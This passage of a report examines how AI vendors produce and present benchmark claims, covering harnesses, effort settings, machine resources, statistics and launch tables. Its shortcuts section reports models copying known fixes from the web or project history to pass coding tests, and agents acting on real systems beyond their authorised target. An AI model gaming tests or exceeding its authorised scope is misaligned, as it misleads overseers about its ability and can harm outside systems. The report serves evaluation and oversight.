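| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort level, scores differed by 36 to 80 points depending on the harness. The max run was also cheaper with the adapter, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 in the standard harness, because the model didn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

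OpenAI had already argued for its own setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. They found that the standard harness erased the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and compaction on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It therefore argues that the standard harness tests the model under conditions that OpenAI's customers don't face.

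ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a consistent way to compare companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should solve the games using only its own notes. If vendors may bring their own harnesses, it is hard to decide what those harnesses should be allowed to do. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

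Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. The adapter score is more useful to someone who will use Astra in Codex. A state-of-the-art claim compares models, so they should all be tested on the same basis, either with one shared harness or with each vendor's best. OpenAI's launch table instead compared Astra's 99.9% with standard-harness scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and disclosed Astra's different setup in a footnote. On the standard harness Astra still led Opus 5 by more than 32 points, so OpenAI had a good claim to first place but exaggerated the margin. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect, because Sol had scored only 38.3% with much the same settings.

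By December, which model ranked first depended on the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have truthfully claimed the top score if they named the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

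Coding scores depend on the harness too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, and its main chart now leaves out earlier results.

### Instructions and effort

A harness also includes written instructions for the model. On FrontierCode, which grades whether maintainers would accept the code, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions, and aim for "clean, mergeable code". These instructions are close to what FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says it adapted the message from the one in Codex and didn't optimise it for the test. That is a fair defence, since Codex users get something similar. But the footnote about the message is attached only to Astra's scores. If Sol ran without the message, part of Astra's four-to-six-point improvement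 over Sol could come from the instructions. OpenAI gives no score for Astra without them.

Fair grading sometimes requires an instruction to the model. For example, Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

Raising the reasoning effort helps some models much more than others. Cursor measured this on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, with access to the internet and the projects' later history blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 74.4% at low effort to 82.0% at max, while GPT-5.5 barely changed, scoring 74.2% at medium and 74.4% at extra high.

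Effort can also change the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at max effort, but the top models are tied at 62 at the next effort level down. A vendor that claims a lead at max effort should also give the cost, because many customers will never use that setting.

### Attempts, time limits and token limits

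Vendors use two kinds of score when a model attempts each task more than once. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@4 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in four attempts, so it is never lower than pass@1 on the same attempts and can be much higher. For example, Astra scored 88.0% pass@1 and 99.2% pass@4 on SRE-Bench.

Even a pass@1 score is unstable if the tester runs the benchmark only once. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. They conclude that an improvement of two or three points may be noise. Artificial Analysis'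 *Coding Agent Benchmarks* averages three attempts per task, and the DeepSWE leaderboard averages four.

Limits affect scores when models reach them. Sol did so on OpenAI's newer ExploitBench set, and loosening the limits doubled its score. Epoch AI lets a model use two million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, not counting text reread from a cache, and finds that models rarely run out unless stuck in a loop. A limit that models rarely reach is a good choice for measuring ability.

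On ExploitGym, OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol and said this had little impact because both models are fast. Astra leads by twelve points, so a small effect probably wouldn't change its rank. But Sol scored 30.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 is listed at 30.4%, so even a small effect could change the order of those two.

Testers also have to decide how to treat a run that ends early. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, according to Epoch AI, a model that runs out of time fails the task, but errors by the model's provider or the test machines don't count. This is reasonable, although a slow server can also make a model run out of time.

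Some testers leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. The effect is usually tiny. Epoch's own version omits 16 tasks, and omitting them would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on one public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But if a model solved 375 of the 500 tasks and testers left out 23 of the tasks it failed, its score would rise from 75.0% to 78.6%.

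### Machine resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task ran in a container with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, while the leaderboard's system let it go over temporarily.

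Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks, in the same harness, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with the strict limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, so the model must have been solving tasks that it couldn't solve before.

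One of these tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science software. This works on a large machine, but on a small one they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Both approaches are valid, but the size of the machine can decide which of two models wins.

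The effect is smaller on lighter tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but they haven't measured this.

Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead below 3 points until both setups are documented and matched. This advice is more credible because Anthropic sells one of the leading models and has often led these tables. Most launch posts, including Anthropic's, don't give the size of the machine used to run the tests.

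### Safeguards on or off

A tester who leaves a model's safeguards on has to decide what to do when the safeguards interrupt an ordinary test. Claude Fable passes some requests to a weaker fallback model, and testers have handled this in several ways. Fable 5.2's leaderboard score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, leaves out nine tasks that used the fallback model, according to Newsroom America. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI counted the fallback model's answers as Fable 5.1's. On three science tests, OpenAI gave Fable no score because Fable refuses most of the questions.

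Leaving tasks out can inflate the model's score if they are hard, and accepting the fallback's answers scores a mixture of two models. Subscribers would get that mixture, so scoring it is better for a claim about the product. For a claim about the underlying model, the vendor needs a run without the safeguards. In every case, the vendor should report how many tasks were affected.

### Shortcuts and escapes

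A test can also measure the wrong thing if the model finds the answer instead of working it out. Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable because the real fixes are public. The model can find a fix in the repository if the tester leaves in the project's later history, or online if it has internet access.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor checked whether models were copying existing fixes. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, the model had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Cursor then removed the history and blocked all internet access except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer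 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Copying a fix doesn't mean that the model couldn't have written one. The auditor found that 63% of Opus's successes were copied, which is roughly 400 tasks, but the stricter setup cost it only about 100. It could therefore solve about three-quarters as many tasks as it had copied without looking up the answer. But a tester can't know this without running the stricter version, and the size of the drop varies between models. Jain gives these results for SWE-bench Multilingual:

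| Model and effort | Standard setup | History and web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup but by 6.0 when the shortcuts are blocked, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Composer scores above GPT-5.5 in the standard setup and below it with the shortcuts blocked. Some of the gain from higher effort also seems to come from looking things up. Between low and max effort, Opus 4.8 gained 11.7 points in the standard setup and 7.7 with the shortcuts blocked.

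Some of the lost points may have come from legitimate work, since a model without internet access can't read online documentation. Cursor also has a private benchmark to promote, so it gains from distrust of public ones. But it published a very poor result for its own model, and other testers had already taken the problem seriously. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of it, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE took its place. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current index includes neither benchmark.

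The repairs are simple but easy to get wrong. Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hides the history until grading and blocks GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. It warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that official copies of the benchmark may still be vulnerable. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its test environments, but older copies still have the problem.

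In 2026, agents in some evaluation runs also acted on real systems outside the test, as they did on ExploitGym. Testers therefore have to block outside connections by default and monitor runs as they happen, both to protect other people and to keep the score accurate. OpenAI now tests for this behaviour by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

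### How uncertain a score is

Even a perfectly controlled test has a limited number of tasks. With different tasks of the same kind, the model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. To halve the standard error, a tester needs four times as many tasks.

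In the Astra launch table, Astra has 74.1% on DeepSWE and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 73.8%. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the calculation for Astra is:

√(0.741 × 0.259/113) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

The 95% range for Astra therefore runs from about 66% to 82%. Gemini's standard error is also 4.1 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.1² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points. Astra's lead is 0.3 points, about a twentieth of that standard error. The benchmark would need about 170,000 tasks for a true lead of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors.

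The lead is also smaller than the 0.9 points a single task is worth. Neither score can come from one run of all 113 tasks, since 83 passes would give 73.5% and 84 would give 74.3%. Both are probably averages over several runs, like those on the public leaderboard.

Repeating the test reduces the standard error less than the number of attempts may suggest. Four runs of 113 tasks make 452 attempts, and putting 452 into the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. But four attempts at one task provide less information about a model's general programming ability than one attempt at each of four tasks. Repeats average out the randomness in the model's attempts but not in the choice of tasks, so the true standard error is between 2.1 and 4.1 points.

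Even if OpenAI claims only the higher score on these particular 113 tasks, so that the choice of tasks no longer matters, scores still vary by chance between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks. If DeepSWE scores vary to a similar degree, the standard deviation for 113 tasks would be about 3.2 points for one run and 1.6 for an average of four. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, still seven times the lead.

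The scores don't show that the two models are equally good, either. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%.

### Comparing models task by task

The 5.8-point figure is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for every model and some are hard for every model, and neither kind helps to separate them. Only the tasks on which they disagree do. If Astra alone solves *b* tasks and Gemini alone solves *c*, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is approximately:

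√(*b* + *c*)/*n*

If the two models' results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 44 of the 113 tasks at these scores, and the standard error would be the same 5.8 points as before. If they disagreed on only 16 tasks, the standard error would fall to √16/113, or 3.5 points. The paired comparison can therefore detect smaller differences without extra runs.

It still has limits on a benchmark this small. If two models are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is like a coin toss. Five such tasks would all favour the same model by chance 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the smallest convincing lead in one run of each model is therefore six tasks, or 5.3 points, and only if the leader also solved every task the other model did. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, six tasks are worth 9.1 points. This makes Anthropic's 3-point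 rule too lenient for tests of this size, unless the tester repeats them several times.

Anyone with both models' results on each task could make this comparison in a spreadsheet, but a launch table gives only totals.

### The best of several effort settings

Below the Astra table, OpenAI notes that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". This is useful to readers who want to know the best a model can do, but it biases the score upward, because each effort setting's result depends partly on chance and the highest result tends to be the one that chance raised most.

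If all six of Astra's effort settings were equally good on a test, the best of the six results would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the true score. With the standard deviation of 1.6 points estimated above for DeepSWE, that adds about 2 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because the lower settings are often worse and unlikely to produce the best result. The bias also partly cancels out if every model in the table had the same number of tries, but not if a rival was tested at only one setting.

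The ARC-AGI-3 results may include a small example of this. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort, but 98.4% and 98.6% at the two higher effort settings. More reasoning is unlikely to have hurt, so the difference may well be luck. A vendor can avoid the problem by choosing the setting in advance, or by choosing it with one set of runs and reporting the score from a new set.

### What a vendor should report

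Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified is a good model for a run report. It gives the prompt, the tools, the tasks left out, the token limits, the environment and a dated list of changes. For a launch, the minimum should be:

- the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how many tasks ended in a refusal or a fallback to another model
- the benchmark version, and any tasks left out, with the reason
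- the harness and its version, the tools it provided, how it handled long conversations, and the full instructions
- the effort level, how the vendor chose it, and the scores at the other levels it tried
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
- the limits on time, turns and tokens, and which errors didn't count as failures
- the memory and processing power that each task was guaranteed, and the point at which the system stopped it
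- what the model could reach on the network, and whether the repository contained later history
- the result of every attempt at every task, with the standard error and the average cost

The vendor should give the same details for its rivals' scores, or name whoever produced them.

Vendors have reasons to withhold some of this. Their harnesses are commercially valuable, and a full transcript of everything the model wrote and did during an attempt might contain a working exploit or hidden test answers. Vendors could still let an outside auditor check a sample of transcripts for copied fixes. Publishing a list of which tasks the model passed and failed would be much less risky, and it would let anyone compare two models task by task.

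## Writing the claim: the score table, its footnotes and its gaps

After the runs, a vendor boils dozens of scores down to a sentence or two, and many readers see nothing else. Checking such a sentence against the table published with it takes a few minutes. A good one to practise on is OpenAI's statement of September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "is the best model for software engineering to date". These are the coding scores that OpenAI published with it:

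| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 55.8% | 19.1% | 37.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 43.6% | 47.5% |
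| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9% | – | 50.3% | 57.8% | – | 42.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | – | 61.2 | 65.1 |

Astra has the top score on only three of the six rows, but there is a respectable case for the claim. It trails narrowly on the other three, where Claude Fable 5 beats it by 0.4 points or less and Claude Opus 5 beats it on two, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Fable at the time, on every row that has a score for both. It also leads each of the four rivals by more than five points on at least one row.

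The case for Astra is weakest against Opus 5. On the four rows that have a score for every model, Astra's average is 1.6 points higher than Opus 5's. Four-fifths of that gap comes from Terminal-Bench, where Astra's lead amounts to three or four tasks out of 66. Opus 5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index, the only average in the table that an outsider calculated.

### Missing rivals and empty cells

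Three of the four rivals are Claude models, and the fourth is from Google's cheaper Flash line. The table includes no Meta, Grok or Chinese models. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 75.4% on DeepSWE, above every model in OpenAI's table. If that score came from a comparable setup, Astra wasn't first on DeepSWE on launch day. It would then lead only on Terminal-Bench and on a test that no one outside OpenAI can run.

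The full launch table has 40 rows, or 160 cells for the four rivals, and 89 of those cells contain a dash instead of a score. Gemini has only eight scores, five of them in coding. The coding section is nearly complete by comparison, with three of its 24 cells empty, but two of those three matter for the claim.

One missing score is Fable 5.1's on the coding index. Artificial Analysis had already tested the model for its general Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's table shows it at 65.7, well ahead of Astra's 61.2. Fable 5.1 was new, so the coding runs may not have been ready. The other missing score is Opus 5's on database migration. OpenAI holds those tasks and ran both Fable models on them, so it could presumably have run Opus 5 too. Astra has its widest lead in the section on database migration, but that comparison leaves out Opus 5, the model with the best independent coding score.

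Some gaps have an honest explanation, such as Fable's refusals on three science tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, shows why such gaps are hard to fill. When the testing company Vals AI let a weaker Claude model answer whatever Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 came second on a graduate-level science test with 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th. A dash with a footnote is better than either number alone. That explanation doesn't apply to the gap for database migration, which is ordinary programming.

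Readers who skip the table can get the comparison wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had compared Astra with its own previous system and not with the latest models from Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's running text gives comparison figures only for Sol, but the table at the bottom of the page includes scores for Claude and Gemini.

The choice of charts near the top matters for the same reason. On launch day, OpenAI put results from five tests near the top of the post: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Astra leads on all five. The post begins by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model, but the Intelligence Index, on which Astra trails three Claude models, appears only in the table.

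### Who produced the rivals' scores

A vendor can fill in a rival's score by running the rival's model itself, or by copying the score from a leaderboard or the rival's own launch materials. A vendor that runs the model itself has little reason to spend weeks getting the best out of it, and a copied score may come from a different harness or an older version of the test.

OpenAI's footnotes give the origin of the Claude scores for several tests outside coding, but not for the coding tests. According to a note under the table, OpenAI ran the GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API, but the note doesn't cover rival models. Of the 21 rival scores in the coding section, three are on Artificial Analysis's index, and two are on OpenAI's private tasks, so OpenAI must have produced those two itself. The other 16 have no stated source.

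A reader can sometimes work out where a score came from by checking public leaderboards. In the forum post *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, theanonymousone (2026) shared the DeepSWE leaderboard of 20 June, which lists Fable 5 at 70%. OpenAI's table lists it at 69.9%, so OpenAI probably copied the score from that leaderboard. Copying from a neutral leaderboard is fine, but if OpenAI ran Astra itself and took the rivals' scores from elsewhere, the comparison could easily be off by more than the 0.3 points that separate Astra from Gemini on DeepSWE.

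### What the notes change

Only one of the seventeen footnotes is about coding, and it discloses Astra's extra instruction on FrontierCode. Astra trails on both FrontierCode rows, so the footnote doesn't affect a lead, but it makes the near-tie less secure. If the instruction raised Astra's score by one point, Astra would drop from second to fourth on FrontierCode Extended without it.

OpenAI reports Astra's best score at any effort setting, which biases the scores upward and means that different rows may come from different settings. A customer who uses one setting for everything may therefore not get all the results in the column. OpenAI doesn't name the setting behind each coding score or say whether the rivals' scores are also the best of several.

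OpenAI also doesn't say whether Astra had its memory feature during the coding tests. The feature, introduced in the coding section, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session in Codex. At launch it was experimental, and users had to switch it on in a configuration file. It would make no difference on short tasks, but it might on an eight-hour Terminal-Bench task.

A test condition that greatly changes the size of a lead should be in the table, next to the score. In the ARC-AGI-3 row, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses. A Hacker News commenter quoted a launch-day note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" in Astra's harness, which would reduce the gain from 92 points to about 70. The footnote on the test, as it stood on 5 September, says only that the harness changes two settings. The commenter suspected that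 OpenAI kept the lower figure because correcting Sol's score would have meant correcting Opus 5's too.

### Price and speed

The speed figures in OpenAI's post are for computer use, such as 47% less time per task than Sol on OSWorld 2.0. The post gives no time or cost per coding task, so readers can't tell from the table which model is the best value for a programming team.

The June leaderboard for DeepSWE shows how much cost can matter. Fable 5 scored 70% at an average of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 67% at $7.23. Fable 5 cost three times as much for a lead within the margins of error (4 and 6 points), so most teams would have been right to choose GPT-5.5 for that kind of work. On the same test in September, Astra was only 1.4 points ahead of Sol and 0.3 ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A cost column might well have moved Astra off first place.

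### A sentence the scores would justify

The table justifies one strong claim without reservation: Astra is OpenAI's best coding model. It beats Sol on all six rows, by between 1.4 and 21.2 points. For the comparison with rivals, OpenAI could have written something like this:

> GPT-6 Astra is our best model for software engineering, and one of the best available in September 2026. It scored highest of the six models we compared on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It came within about a point of the leading Claude models on FrontierCode 1.1 and Artificial Analysis's coding index.

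That claim is still good publicity, and it specifies the tests, the field and the date. The phrase "to date" no longer gives a clear date once a page has been online for a few weeks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, higher than every score in OpenAI's row.

The claim "the best model for software engineering" is stronger than this evidence supports. No rival in the table is clearly better, so the claim isn't absurd, but Anthropic could have used the same table to make a similar claim for Opus 5 by leading with the index.

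### The posts of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a vaguer claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says in its summary that Fable "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Its table covers fourteen tests in fifteen lines, because one test is scored in two ways. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts thirteen lines on which one of the new Claude models leads. One of the two losses is to Anthropic's own Opus 5.5.

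That tally needs the same checks as OpenAI's. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, found that seven rows, half the tests, have a dash instead of a score for at least one main rival, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The effort levels also differ. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1% at its "Xhigh" setting and Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium setting, which may explain some of the eight-point gap.

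On coding, though, Anthropic's evidence is stronger than OpenAI's was in September. Fable beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 4.4 on FrontierSWE v2, another test of software engineering. Even at the lower "High" setting, its FrontierCode score of 45.3% was above Astra's 42.8%. Anthropic also published costs, which let a reader see what the top score is worth:

| Model and effort on FrontierCode 2.0 | Score | Average cost per task |
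|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, High | 45.3% | $6.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Max | 45.5% | $12.82 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Max | below 49.1% | $44.70 |

Fable's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 5.5's, but Fable achieved nearly the same score for about half the total price. Raising Fable's effort from Xhigh to the maximum made it far more expensive and slightly worse. Anyone who assumed that the score in the launch table came from the highest setting would have paid more for a lower score. According to Franzen, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding. The claim of "a new bar in coding" therefore holds for the hardest jobs, but it isn't a recommendation to use Fable for everything.

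Anthropic's comparison was out of date in eight days, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI called the model "a new standard for professional work", but gave its coding section the much milder heading "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style".

Outside results suggest that the milder heading was wise. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the general index and none on the coding index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on coding than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers in one component test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on the researchers' own benchmark but called it bad at software engineering. The benchmark's 206 tasks are spread over eleven fields,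 with an average of fewer than 19 per field, so the verdict on coding probably rests on a small sample.

OpenAI still used superlatives. Newsroom America reports that the company believes GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. The model came first on one of Artificial Analysis's two main science tests and second to Fable 5.2 on the other. This repeats the September pattern in a field where fewer readers would think to check the claim.

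### Customer quotations as evidence

According to Anthropic, customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests. Quotations from such customers have two strengths. They describe the customer's own work, which is more varied than a benchmark, and they come from a named person at a named company, who has some reputation at stake.

Readers can check little in the quotations in the Astra post. Alex Mashrabov of Higgsfield AI reported "up to 20% fewer tokens than other models we've tested", but didn't name the models, and "up to" means 20% was the best case. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes legal software, described Astra as a significant improvement over Sol but gave no figures. Silas Alberti of Cognition called Astra state-of-the-art on the company's "internal testing benchmark". This seems to refer to software testing rather than coding, because in the rest of the quotation Alberti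 discusses testing and praises clearer videos and shorter reports.

Cognition also had a commercial interest in Astra. Devin would use Astra from launch day, so praise for Astra also advertised Devin. This doesn't make Alberti's statement false, but the FrontierCode results that Cognition publishes are much better evidence than a sentence in another company's launch post.

The most useful quotation in the post is from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The foundation had published its method, and a reader can look up how it runs the games, what the baseline is, and how Astra did in each harness.

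Franzen reports that Joe Haddad, an engineer at Vercel, said Fable 5.2 finished projects within days that had taken weeks with other models. This account is more concrete than most, but Fable may have benefited from the earlier work, and nobody gave another model a second attempt. Franzen suggests instead measuring how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Vendors' customer quotations would be more useful if they asked each early customer for both numbers, with the old model and the new one.

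Early testers may also have used a different checkpoint, or saved version, from the one that went on sale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some testers found GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops, gave confusing answers and stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. That may be true, but if criticism of an early version is discounted for that reason, praise for an early version should be too. A vendor should date its quotations and say which version the customer used.

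### What the post leaves out about a model's origins

A company can take a model whose weights another company has published, train it further for coding, and sell it under a new name. This is a sensible way to build a specialised model, but the launch post can mislead if the company presents all of the model's ability as its own work or doesn't name the base model.

If a company doesn't name the base model, the most obvious loss is that readers can't compare the two models' scores. A specialised model that scores 60% is much more impressive if the base scored 40% than if the base scored 58%. If the base was trained on a benchmark's solutions, the new model may retain them, even if the company that adapted it was careful with its own data. Buyers may also need to know the base to comply with its licence or with an employer's rule about where a model comes from.

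OpenAI set a good example with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It named Sol as the base model and published scores for the two side by side, so readers could see what the extra training improved and what it made worse. Both models were OpenAI's own, but a company that builds on someone else's weights could do the same with one sentence and one more column in the table. When a launch post has neither, a buyer can ask the vendor whether it trained the model from scratch.

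### Corrections after publication

Launch documents contain mistakes, and vendors fix some of them within days. The system card for Astra opens with a change log that has six entries from September 2026. Two add appendices about new products, and most of the others concern the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI clarified what those tests can prove, updated some of them and removed a chart "to reduce confusion".

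OpenAI acknowledged wrong scores in only one log entry. On 22 September, nineteen days after publication, it revised Astra's results on the HealthBench medical tests because of a "misconfiguration". The log doesn't include the old values, the size of the change or an explanation of the misconfiguration. It also has no reference to the launch post, where OpenAI had listed Astra at 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, so a reader can't tell whether the same fault affected that score.

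Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 system card on 11 June, two days after the launch. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic had mislabelled some figures and given a wrong effort level. A wrong effort level can mislead a buyer about how much it costs to get a given score.

Launch posts get less careful treatment than system cards, although far more people read them. OpenAI edited the Astra post within two days. The launch-day copy lists Amazon's cloud service as a way to get the model, and the 5 September copy adds Microsoft's. The later copy has no change log.

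Some scores seem to have changed as well. Vellum's copy of the Terminal-Bench row has Astra at 57.7%, Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0%. Analytics Vidhya, which lists the figures OpenAI published, has the same scores for Astra and Opus 5. By 5 September, OpenAI's post had 57.9%, 52.6% and 44.5%. Two websites are unlikely to have made the same typing errors, so OpenAI most likely updated the row soon after publication. The ranking stayed the same, and the largest change, 2.5 points, raised the score of a rival model, Fable 5. But the older figures are still online, and a reader who finds both sets can't tell which is right or why they differ.

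A vendor that corrects a score should give the old and new values, the cause and the date, and say whether the correction changes any claim in the launch post. The correction should appear in both the post and the system card. If a vendor doesn't do this, anyone who plans to rely on a launch score should save a dated copy of the page.

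## Having outsiders test the model before release

A vendor can avoid some disputes over its scores by letting outsiders test the model before launch. Most of these testers want to know how dangerous a model is, so their results are relevant to security claims far more often than to coding claims.

### Who tests, and on what terms

| Tester | What it is | What it mainly tests | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
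| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government body | Hacking ability, safeguards, behaviour | UK taxpayers |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Risks to national security | US taxpayers |
| METR | Research non-profit | How long a software task a model can complete | Donors |
| Irregular | Private security lab | Hacking ability | Not stated in its report on GPT-6 Astra |
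| Benchmark owners | Universities, foundations, companies | Their own benchmark | Varies |

Some outside testers get much more access than others. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, four versions of the model: an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, one that would help with biology requests the public version refuses, and two with safeguards on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had one near-final checkpoint for three days. On two of those days, it could also read the model's chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before answering.

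The published terms don't give any of these testers the power to stop a launch. Companies share models with AISI voluntarily. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. An outside finding delays a release only if the company thinks it should, or if a government uses some other power to intervene, as the US government did with its export directive in June.

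### The US review in 2026

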